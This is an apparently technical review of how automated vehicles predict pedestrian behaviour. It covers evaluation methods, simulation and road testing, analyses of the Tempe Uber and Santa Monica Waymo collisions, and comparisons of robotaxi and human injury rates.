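In virtual reality, researchers can safely show many people the same approaching car and record every gap they reject. But the simulation lacks real danger, and usually also the errands, companions and weather that affect real crossings. Participants also cross repeatedly, on average 18 times each in the experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues. Such data are useful for measuring how a choice changes with the car's speed or braking, but are a poor basis for estimating how many people will step out at a real crosswalk.

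Drone recordings give accurate positions for everyone in view. Herman and colleagues note that these recordings cover few locations and lack details such as where a person is looking. The recordings can also make a test too easy, because a drone can record a pedestrian whom a parked van would hide from a car.

Dashboard video shows pedestrians' posture and head direction from the car's viewpoint. But the JAAD and PIE datasets give positions in the image, and a planner needs positions on the ground. The recordings also include a human driver's reactions, and a model can incorrectly treat the effects of those reactions as properties of the pedestrian.

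Recordings from a vehicle with a full set of sensors provide ground positions, but seeing the sensors may change how people behave. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* reports faster reactions, which suggests such an effect.

Testing a model in a new place shows some of these weaknesses. The classifiers that Vinkestijn and You trained on PIE did little better than chance on JAAD. The two datasets differ in their cameras and labels as well as their streets, so this result does not isolate the effect of location. A cleaner test would be to train a model on the nuScenes recordings from Boston and test it on those from Singapore.

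Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, report a smaller drop in accuracy for networks that predict the paths of all kinds of road users. They trained the networks on four public datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. The most accurate network's best-path ADE rose from 0.50 m to 0.57 m. In 50 nuPlan scenes chosen because road users had to interact, its ADE was 0.87 m. A test on a new city should therefore report difficult encounters separately, since a good average may come mostly from people and cars that are easy to predict.

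### Whether better predictions produce better driving

Bouzidi and colleagues then connected the predictors to two planners and ran them in the 50 interactive scenes. One planner used only the most probable path of each road user, while the other made contingency plans for several paths. Every road user except the ego vehicle followed its recorded track. The driving score combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1.

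| Predictor | Best-path ADE on familiar data | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction (the recorded future) | 0 m | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Wayformer, a neural network | 0.50 m | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| MTR, a larger network | 0.60 m | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 m | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Simple kinematic rules | 2.2–3.9 m | 0.70 | 0.75 |

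With the single-path planner, the simple rules did as well as the best networks, and the networks were better only when the planner could use several paths. Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes, compared with one for the contingency planner. Replacing the planner can therefore improve safety more than improving the predictor. The differences between the networks are less certain. For example, with the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one collision and MTR had four, which are too few collisions to conclude that the smaller network is safer.

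*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in simulations where other road users could react to the car. Each experiment used 50 scenarios per predictor. A predictor's error during the simulated drives was a much better guide to how well the car drove than its average error on fixed recordings, which was not reliable. The two errors differ because the predictor affects how the car drives, which changes how the people and vehicles around it respond.

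Computing time mattered as well. The scores below are for DESPOT, the search algorithm that Bai and colleagues used on their golf cart.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LaneGCN, a neural network | 24 ms | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies similar recorded tracks) | 224 ms | 0.53 | 0.69 |

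An engineer should test a predictor on the computer the car will use. Tran and colleagues used a single simulator and counted any approach within 1 m as a collision, so their ranking of predictors may not hold under other conditions.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how much driving suffers when predictions jump from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that jumps explain why the single-path planner did badly with some networks, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between jumps and driving performance. The effect may depend on the planner, so it is worth measuring with the planner the car will use.

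*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction errors and driving scores across 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Lower errors were associated with somewhat worse driving, with correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 for three networks. These correlations don't show that accurate predictions cause worse driving. Traffic jams, for example, could produce the same pattern, because other vehicles are easy to predict and the car makes little progress.

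Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and widely spread predictions in critical ones. The score correlated only weakly with driving performance, at 0.18 to 0.27. A predictor could raise its score by scattering its predicted paths in all directions, which might make a planner freeze.

Complete driving systems, which go from camera images to a planned path, show a similar gap. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the distance between a system's planned path and the recorded one did not correlate significantly with its closed-loop driving score. A score based on simulating the planned path had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight systems.

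Displacement error is useful for rejecting poor pedestrian models but not for choosing among good ones. The final choice should be based on tests with the planner that will use the model.

### Pedestrians in simulation

Replaying recorded pedestrians becomes unrealistic as soon as the car departs from the recording. A pedestrian who crossed because the recorded driver braked will still walk out if the planner under test keeps its speed, although a real person would probably have waited. Someone who waited for the recorded car to pass will keep waiting even if the planner stops for them.

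Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, compared replay with simulated road users who react to the car. Replay inflated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the car caused. Their simulator turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes, so the car can leave its original path and still receive camera and laser data.

In this simulator, the probability that a pedestrian steps out within a short time Δt is 1 − e^(−λΔt), where the rate λ depends on the gap, waiting time, distance to the kerb and other factors. With a λ of 0.22 per second, the probability is 20% within one second, whether the software calculates it in one step or ten. This avoids the excess crossings that a simple gap-acceptance rule produces through repeated draws.

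Pedestrians rarely encountered a yielding car in the recordings, so Li, Zhao and colleagues assumed a value for the effect of yielding. An engineer testing how a planner yields should vary that value. The simulator's images also introduce errors. One driving system's detection score was 0.38 on real images, 0.27 on reconstructed ones and 0.24 when the viewpoint moved 3 m to the side. A failure in simulation may therefore come from the images instead of the planner. The simulator marks moments when its images are too far from the recording to trust.

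CARLA's standard walker receives a destination and a maximum speed, and follows a path while avoiding nearby obstacles. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* that it does not predict the vehicle's motion or decide whether to cross. This can make a planner look better than it is, because a constant-velocity prediction fits the walker well once it is moving, and the planner never meets a pedestrian who studies the traffic, misjudges a gap or changes their mind. The walker can also make a planner look more dangerous than it is, since vehicles in CARLA hit it three times as often as they hit Wang and colleagues' human-like pedestrian.

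Wang, Dogar and colleagues replaced the simulated pedestrian with Markkula and colleagues' model, which includes noisy perception and differences between individuals. The car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away. They ran 20 simulations for each time. Gap acceptance became more realistic and the car braked more smoothly. Unsafe encounters occurred only with certain individuals and conditions, so a test with one average pedestrian could miss them.

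Engineers can find such cases sooner by using a program to search for pedestrian behaviour or timing that brings the car close to a collision. Some earlier systems train simulated adversarial pedestrians to walk into the car, which may lead developers to make a controller too cautious around ordinary people. Wang, Dogar and colleagues instead searched for the most dangerous arrival time for each of 100 plausible simulated pedestrians, with 60 attempts per pedestrian.

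They measured danger by post-encroachment time, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines as the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and the other entering it. If a pedestrian leaves the car's path at 5.0 s and the car arrives at 6.2 s, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s. They used encounters below 1.5 s as test cases. The measure misses some dangerous encounters, such as one in which the pedestrian jumps back before entering the car's path.

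An adversarial search does not measure how common a danger is. If an encounter has a 1% chance of becoming a near miss, 60 attempts will produce at least one near miss 45% of the time. An engineer should therefore rerun each dangerous case with new random draws, and estimate how often real pedestrians behave that way before redesigning the planner to handle it.

### On the track and on the road

A track test adds real sensors, delays and brakes. Du and colleagues drove a small electric vehicle around an indoor arena of about 280 m². The vehicle drove on in one test, where a pedestrian walked near the lane, and braked in the other, where the pedestrian was about to cross. They found that the timing between software components was difficult to get right and noticeably affected the safety assessment. A simulation may not reproduce this problem.

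Neither test included a wrong prediction. A developer can test this case by giving the planner one, such as "waits" for a dummy that is about to move into the road. The car should still stop whenever that is physically possible.

On public roads, the model can first run in the background while a human drives. The developer compares its predictions with what pedestrians do, which tests accuracy and calibration without affecting anyone. This test doesn't measure how pedestrians respond to the automated planner, so the next step is automated driving with a safety driver. Each time the safety driver intervenes, the developer should simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

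Road tests are still too small to measure rare collisions. After n encounters without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million collision-free encounters, and a major software change may make earlier encounters less relevant.

### A checklist for an assessor

Passing an official test does not necessarily show that a car predicts pedestrians well. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. A car could pass a track version of this test by assuming that the pedestrian will keep moving at a constant velocity.

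Two voluntary standards address prediction. IEEE 2846, from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users, such as their maximum speed, that a developer's safety model should include, but does not set their values. UL 4600 requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough, which must cover prediction. Neither standard sets a minimum prediction score. Requirements vary by country and change often, so an assessor should check the current rules where the vehicle will operate.

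Beyond those rules, an assessor can ask the developer for the following:

1. A statement of what the model predicts (intent, a crossing decision or a path), how far ahead, and how the training labels define it.
2. Results from the streets where the vehicle will drive, using people and locations that were not in the training data.
3. Separate results for people who step out, stop or turn back, and for children, older people and darkness.
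4. The error of the most probable path, as well as that of the best one.
5. A calibration check that includes probabilities near the planner's braking threshold, with the number of different people behind each figure.
6. The share of missed crossers at a stated false-alarm limit for each horizon.
7. Driving results with the actual planner and computer, compared with constant-velocity and perfect predictions.
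8. Simulations in which the pedestrians come from a different model than the predictor, respond to braking, and sometimes hesitate or retreat.
9. Track tests with deliberately wrong predictions and realistic brake delays.
10. Records of safety-driver interventions, and a rule for which tests to repeat after each software change.

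## How the models fail in urban traffic

Pedestrian models often rely on six assumptions that are regularly false in city traffic. Most assume that people cross only at crosswalks, that each encounter involves one person and one vehicle, and that nobody changes a decision once it is made. They also tend to assume that the car can see everyone, that pedestrians are attentive adults, and that habits are the same everywhere.

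### People who cross away from a crosswalk

The hybrid automaton described earlier lets a pedestrian turn into the road only at a crosswalk. If someone crosses elsewhere, it predicts that they will continue along the sidewalk, so the car keeps its speed. The software in the 2018 Tempe collision also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the software recorded.

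The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the class to infer a goal, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions and started again. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

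| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None in the SUV's path | The radar detected the woman |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | The laser scanner registered a new object |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | The class changed, so there was no history |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | The class stayed the same, so the software could use her track and a goal |
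| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | Each change erased the history |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | The class changed again |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The software expected a cyclist riding with the traffic |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | The SUV planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible |
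| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.2 s before impact, the software predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used her measured velocity to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

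The constant-velocity baseline would probably have done better. Judging from the lane widths, the pedestrian walked about 9 m between the first detection and the impact, or roughly 1.7 m/s. Projecting her path forward at that speed would have put her in the SUV's lane as it arrived. The more elaborate prediction failed because it depended on how the system classified her, which kept changing.

A correct prediction 2.5 s before impact would still have left the SUV enough room to stop. It was about 48 m away and travelling at 19.9 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 m to stop. At 1.2 s before impact, only 22 m remained. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 17.4 to about 15.5 m/s.

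To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and began to steer 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a source of several contributing factors.

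Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered the situation. The stretch of road where the crash happened had no sidewalk, but a one-day count found 66 pedestrians along it. A nearby concert probably raised the number.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 88 m away and began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what had gone wrong.

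The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed, assuming perfect sensors. The system avoided a collision in 17 of them and kept the impact speed below 4.5 m/s in the other three. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. These results support the independent emergency trigger recommended earlier, as long as its prediction does not depend on the object's class.

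### Several pedestrians and vehicles at once

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross two lanes. A van in the near lane stops for them while the automated car approaches in the far lane, 2 s away. A gap-acceptance model that considers only the automated car gives a low probability of crossing, so the car keeps its speed. But the pedestrian may start walking because the van has stopped. The van may also hide the pedestrian from the car.

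Pedestrians often cross one lane at a time, as the recordings from Mumbai showed, but most models cannot represent this. Wang and colleagues compared eight earlier types of pedestrian model, and only one, a statistical model of crossing strategies, covered lane-by-lane crossing. That model predicts which strategy someone will choose, but cannot control a simulated pedestrian. Although Wang and colleagues were presenting their own alternative, the limitation they identify is real, since most gap-acceptance studies use a single lane or a single approaching car.

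Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who crosses in stages, but this fix has worked only in simulation. Adding nearby pedestrians to the hybrid automaton mainly reduced false alarms, which makes the car drive more smoothly but does much less to prevent collisions.

A planner can also use another vehicle's behaviour as evidence of a hidden pedestrian. If a van stops before a crosswalk for no obvious reason, it may be waiting for a pedestrian the car cannot detect, so the car should slow down enough to be able to stop before the crosswalk. Developers would need to test how often this rule causes unnecessary stops behind delivery vans.

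### Pedestrians who change their minds

If a model predicts that every pedestrian will finish crossing, the planner may time the car to pass just behind them. For example, a pedestrian may have cleared the car's path by 1 m when the car is 15 m away, travelling at 15.6 m/s. If they see another vehicle coming and step back at 2 m/s, they are in the car's path again after half a second. The car reaches them half a second later, and it cannot stop in time because it needs 24 m.

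Observational studies cited by Wang and colleagues show that real pedestrians sometimes abandon crossings and step back from danger. Of the eight earlier types of model, only the standard walker in the CARLA simulator could abandon a crossing, and only the hierarchical model by Yang and colleagues included running forward or stepping back from danger.

Ordinary crossings also provide little information about what pedestrians do just before a collision. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* addresses this by training a model only on close encounters. It identifies them using a time-to-collision measure that follows the curved path of a turning vehicle. The usual measure assumes that the vehicle and pedestrian both continue in a straight line, so it can miss a car turning towards a crosswalk or wrongly flag one turning away.

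The trained model reproduced recorded evasive movements better than the other learning methods in the study. It is promising for simulating pedestrians in tests, but the study did not connect it to a car's planner. For now, the better-supported remedy is a planner that keeps the car able to make a hard stop until the pedestrian is well clear.

### Pedestrians the car cannot see

A prediction model forecasts a pedestrian's movement from their track, the record of their detected positions. A person hidden behind a parked van has no track, so the model makes no prediction for them, and a planner that relies on the model sets the same speed as it would for an empty street.

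On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The empty robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but hit her with the right side of its front. She reported minor injuries.

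KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car detected the girl it hit as soon as she emerged and slowed to below 6 mph before contact. If that is accurate, detection did not fail, and a better model of how children cross would have had almost no movement on which to base a prediction.

But the car's speed made a difference. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Going from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car starting at up to √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped in the same distance. The girl had also almost cleared the car's path, since she came from its left and the car hit her on its right. A slightly slower car would probably have missed her, assuming that Waymo's figure for the contact speed is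 right.

The robotaxi was within the 25 mph speed limit, but it had left a 15 mph school zone about 12 m earlier. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining whether the robotaxi was driving cautiously enough. The NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue. On either account, there were reasons to expect a hidden child before the girl came into view. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report.

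A planner can account for hidden people by limiting its speed according to how far ahead someone could first appear. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within:

- 12 m from 8.7 m/s
- 6 m from 5.6 m/s
- 3 m from 3.5 m/s

If applied strictly, this rule would make a car drive very slowly past every row of parked vehicles. Setting the speed by the probability that someone is hidden is more practical, since that probability is much higher outside a school at drop-off time than beside an empty car park. The simulations by Zhu and colleagues support slowing down before the car detects anyone, though they concerned distracted pedestrians at mid-block crosswalks. Koschi and Althoff's set-based method can also include road users who may be hidden, but it requires the planner to be ready for all of them, however unlikely they are to be there.

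### Children and impaired adults

Many models learn mostly or only from data on adults. Examples include the first hybrid automaton and the model that Al-Haideri and Farooq fitted to nuScenes. A model trained on adults may predict that a child will notice the car, judge the gap and wait, so the car brakes too late when the child runs into the road.

Impairment is common among pedestrians who die in crashes. In an earlier study of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes, the NTSB found that alcohol or other drugs had affected the pedestrian's decisions in six. The woman in Tempe had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and video shows her looking towards the SUV only about one second before impact. The 15 cases suggest that a model may make its worst errors about the people most likely to be in a serious crash. They don't show how many people on an ordinary street are impaired, because they are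 not a random sample of pedestrians.

A planner that assumes pedestrians will help avoid a collision, such as one based on PORCA, is particularly prone to fail around toddlers, who may not move aside.

VLM-VPI, which has run only in simulation, varies its braking margin with the pedestrian's age. This helps only if the car correctly identifies which pedestrians need the extra room. A safer default is to give everyone a margin sufficient for a child, and to reduce speed further where children are likely.

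Traffic rules already cover some of the places where a pedestrian may appear without warning. A child may step out from in front of a stopped school bus, but a car that waits behind the bus does not need to predict whether this will happen. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, even after several attempts to correct the problem.

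### Habits that differ between places and change over time

If people in a new city accept shorter gaps in traffic than the people in the training data did, the car will expect them to wait and will brake late. If they are more cautious, the car will slow down for people who were never going to step out. This may partly explain why classifiers trained in Toronto did poorly on other recordings.

Robotaxi companies will encounter pedestrian behaviour that differs from their training data more often as they expand. Waymo is preparing services in London, Munich and Singapore. Traffic drives on the left in London and Singapore, so pedestrians there usually look right first, while those in the United States usually look left first. A network that has learned to associate a glance to the left with an imminent crossing could wrongly predict whether they are about to cross.

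Pedestrians' habits can also depend on the vehicle. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* cites field experiments in which people waited for an automated vehicle to slow down visibly before they crossed. If the vehicle slows only once they start to move, it may drive past people who have priority. But people may become bolder as they get used to automated vehicles.

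Wang and colleagues showed that further training can adapt a pedestrian model to different driving. But the traffic was simulated, so an operator would still need local recordings to check whether the model's new behaviour matches that of real pedestrians.

### Telling prediction failures from other failures

After a collision, an investigator can ask four questions in order:

| Question | Tempe | Santa Monica |
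|---|---|---|
| Could the sensors see the person early enough for the car to stop? | Yes, 5.6 s before impact | Apparently not at 17 mph |
| Did the software detect and classify the person correctly? | It detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian | It detected her immediately, according to Waymo |
| Did it predict the person's path in time? | No | It had almost no track to use |
| Did the planner choose a suitable speed and response? | No, it suppressed emergency braking | It braked hard, but its earlier speed is under investigation |

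The Tempe collision involved failures at three stages. Better prediction of pedestrians' goals alone might not have prevented it, because the software would still have treated the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. The timeline shows that the software failed to identify her correctly. An older summary by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, instead describes the software as eventually identifying her but failing to predict that she would cross.

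The Santa Monica collision was mainly a case of occlusion, and possibly of poor speed choice. At 17 mph, the car may have been unable to stop in time once the girl appeared, but it could have slowed down a few seconds earlier. Whether the collision counts as unavoidable therefore depends on how far back the investigation looks. A collision is unavoidable only if a careful driver would have had no reason to choose a lower speed, for instance when an adult runs out from behind a wall on a quiet road.

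The IIHS found that planning and decision errors, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of the crashes in its sample. Accurate pedestrian predictions do not correct a planner that sets too high a speed.

### Injury rates of robotaxis and human drivers

These failures should be weighed against how often robotaxis injure pedestrians overall. Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

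| | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 (estimated) |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| Miles per crash | 39 million | 2.9 million |

This is a reduction of about 93%. The count of seven is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval for the underlying number of crashes is about 3 to 14, a reduction of roughly 85% to 97% if the human estimate is correct.

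The estimate of the human crash rate is the more uncertain part of the comparison. Waymo divides the number of police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways, by the miles people drove. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) describes an earlier version of the comparison.

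The correction for unreported crashes is a national average and may be wrong for these cities. But even without it, the human estimate would be about 63 crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's cars would still have 89% fewer. The human estimate would have to be about 13 times too high for the difference to disappear.

Other limits are harder to quantify. Waymo acknowledges that it could not match the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also leaves out crashes in which its car hit nothing, such as when a pedestrian falls while jumping out of the way. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to those roads and not to automated driving in general.

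Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it much too low in its headline. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent when they replace ordinary driving, but it cannot show whether a robotaxi is as careful as an attentive driver outside a school, which is the question in Santa Monica.

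The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, supports the general direction of Waymo's results. Researchers removed duplicate and trivial reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

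The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though that sample was small. The study gives no separate figure for pedestrians, so it cannot confirm the 93%. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so their rates could not be calculated, and Waymo's record is not evidence that they are equally safe.

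Even for Waymo, a low injury rate does not show that the pedestrian model is accurate, because good sensors, fast braking and moderate speeds can compensate for many wrong predictions. The figures also count all injuries equally, and seven crashes are too few to compare deaths. Waymo publishes the identifiers of the federal reports behind its counts, so an assessor can look up the seven pedestrian crashes and apply the four questions to each.
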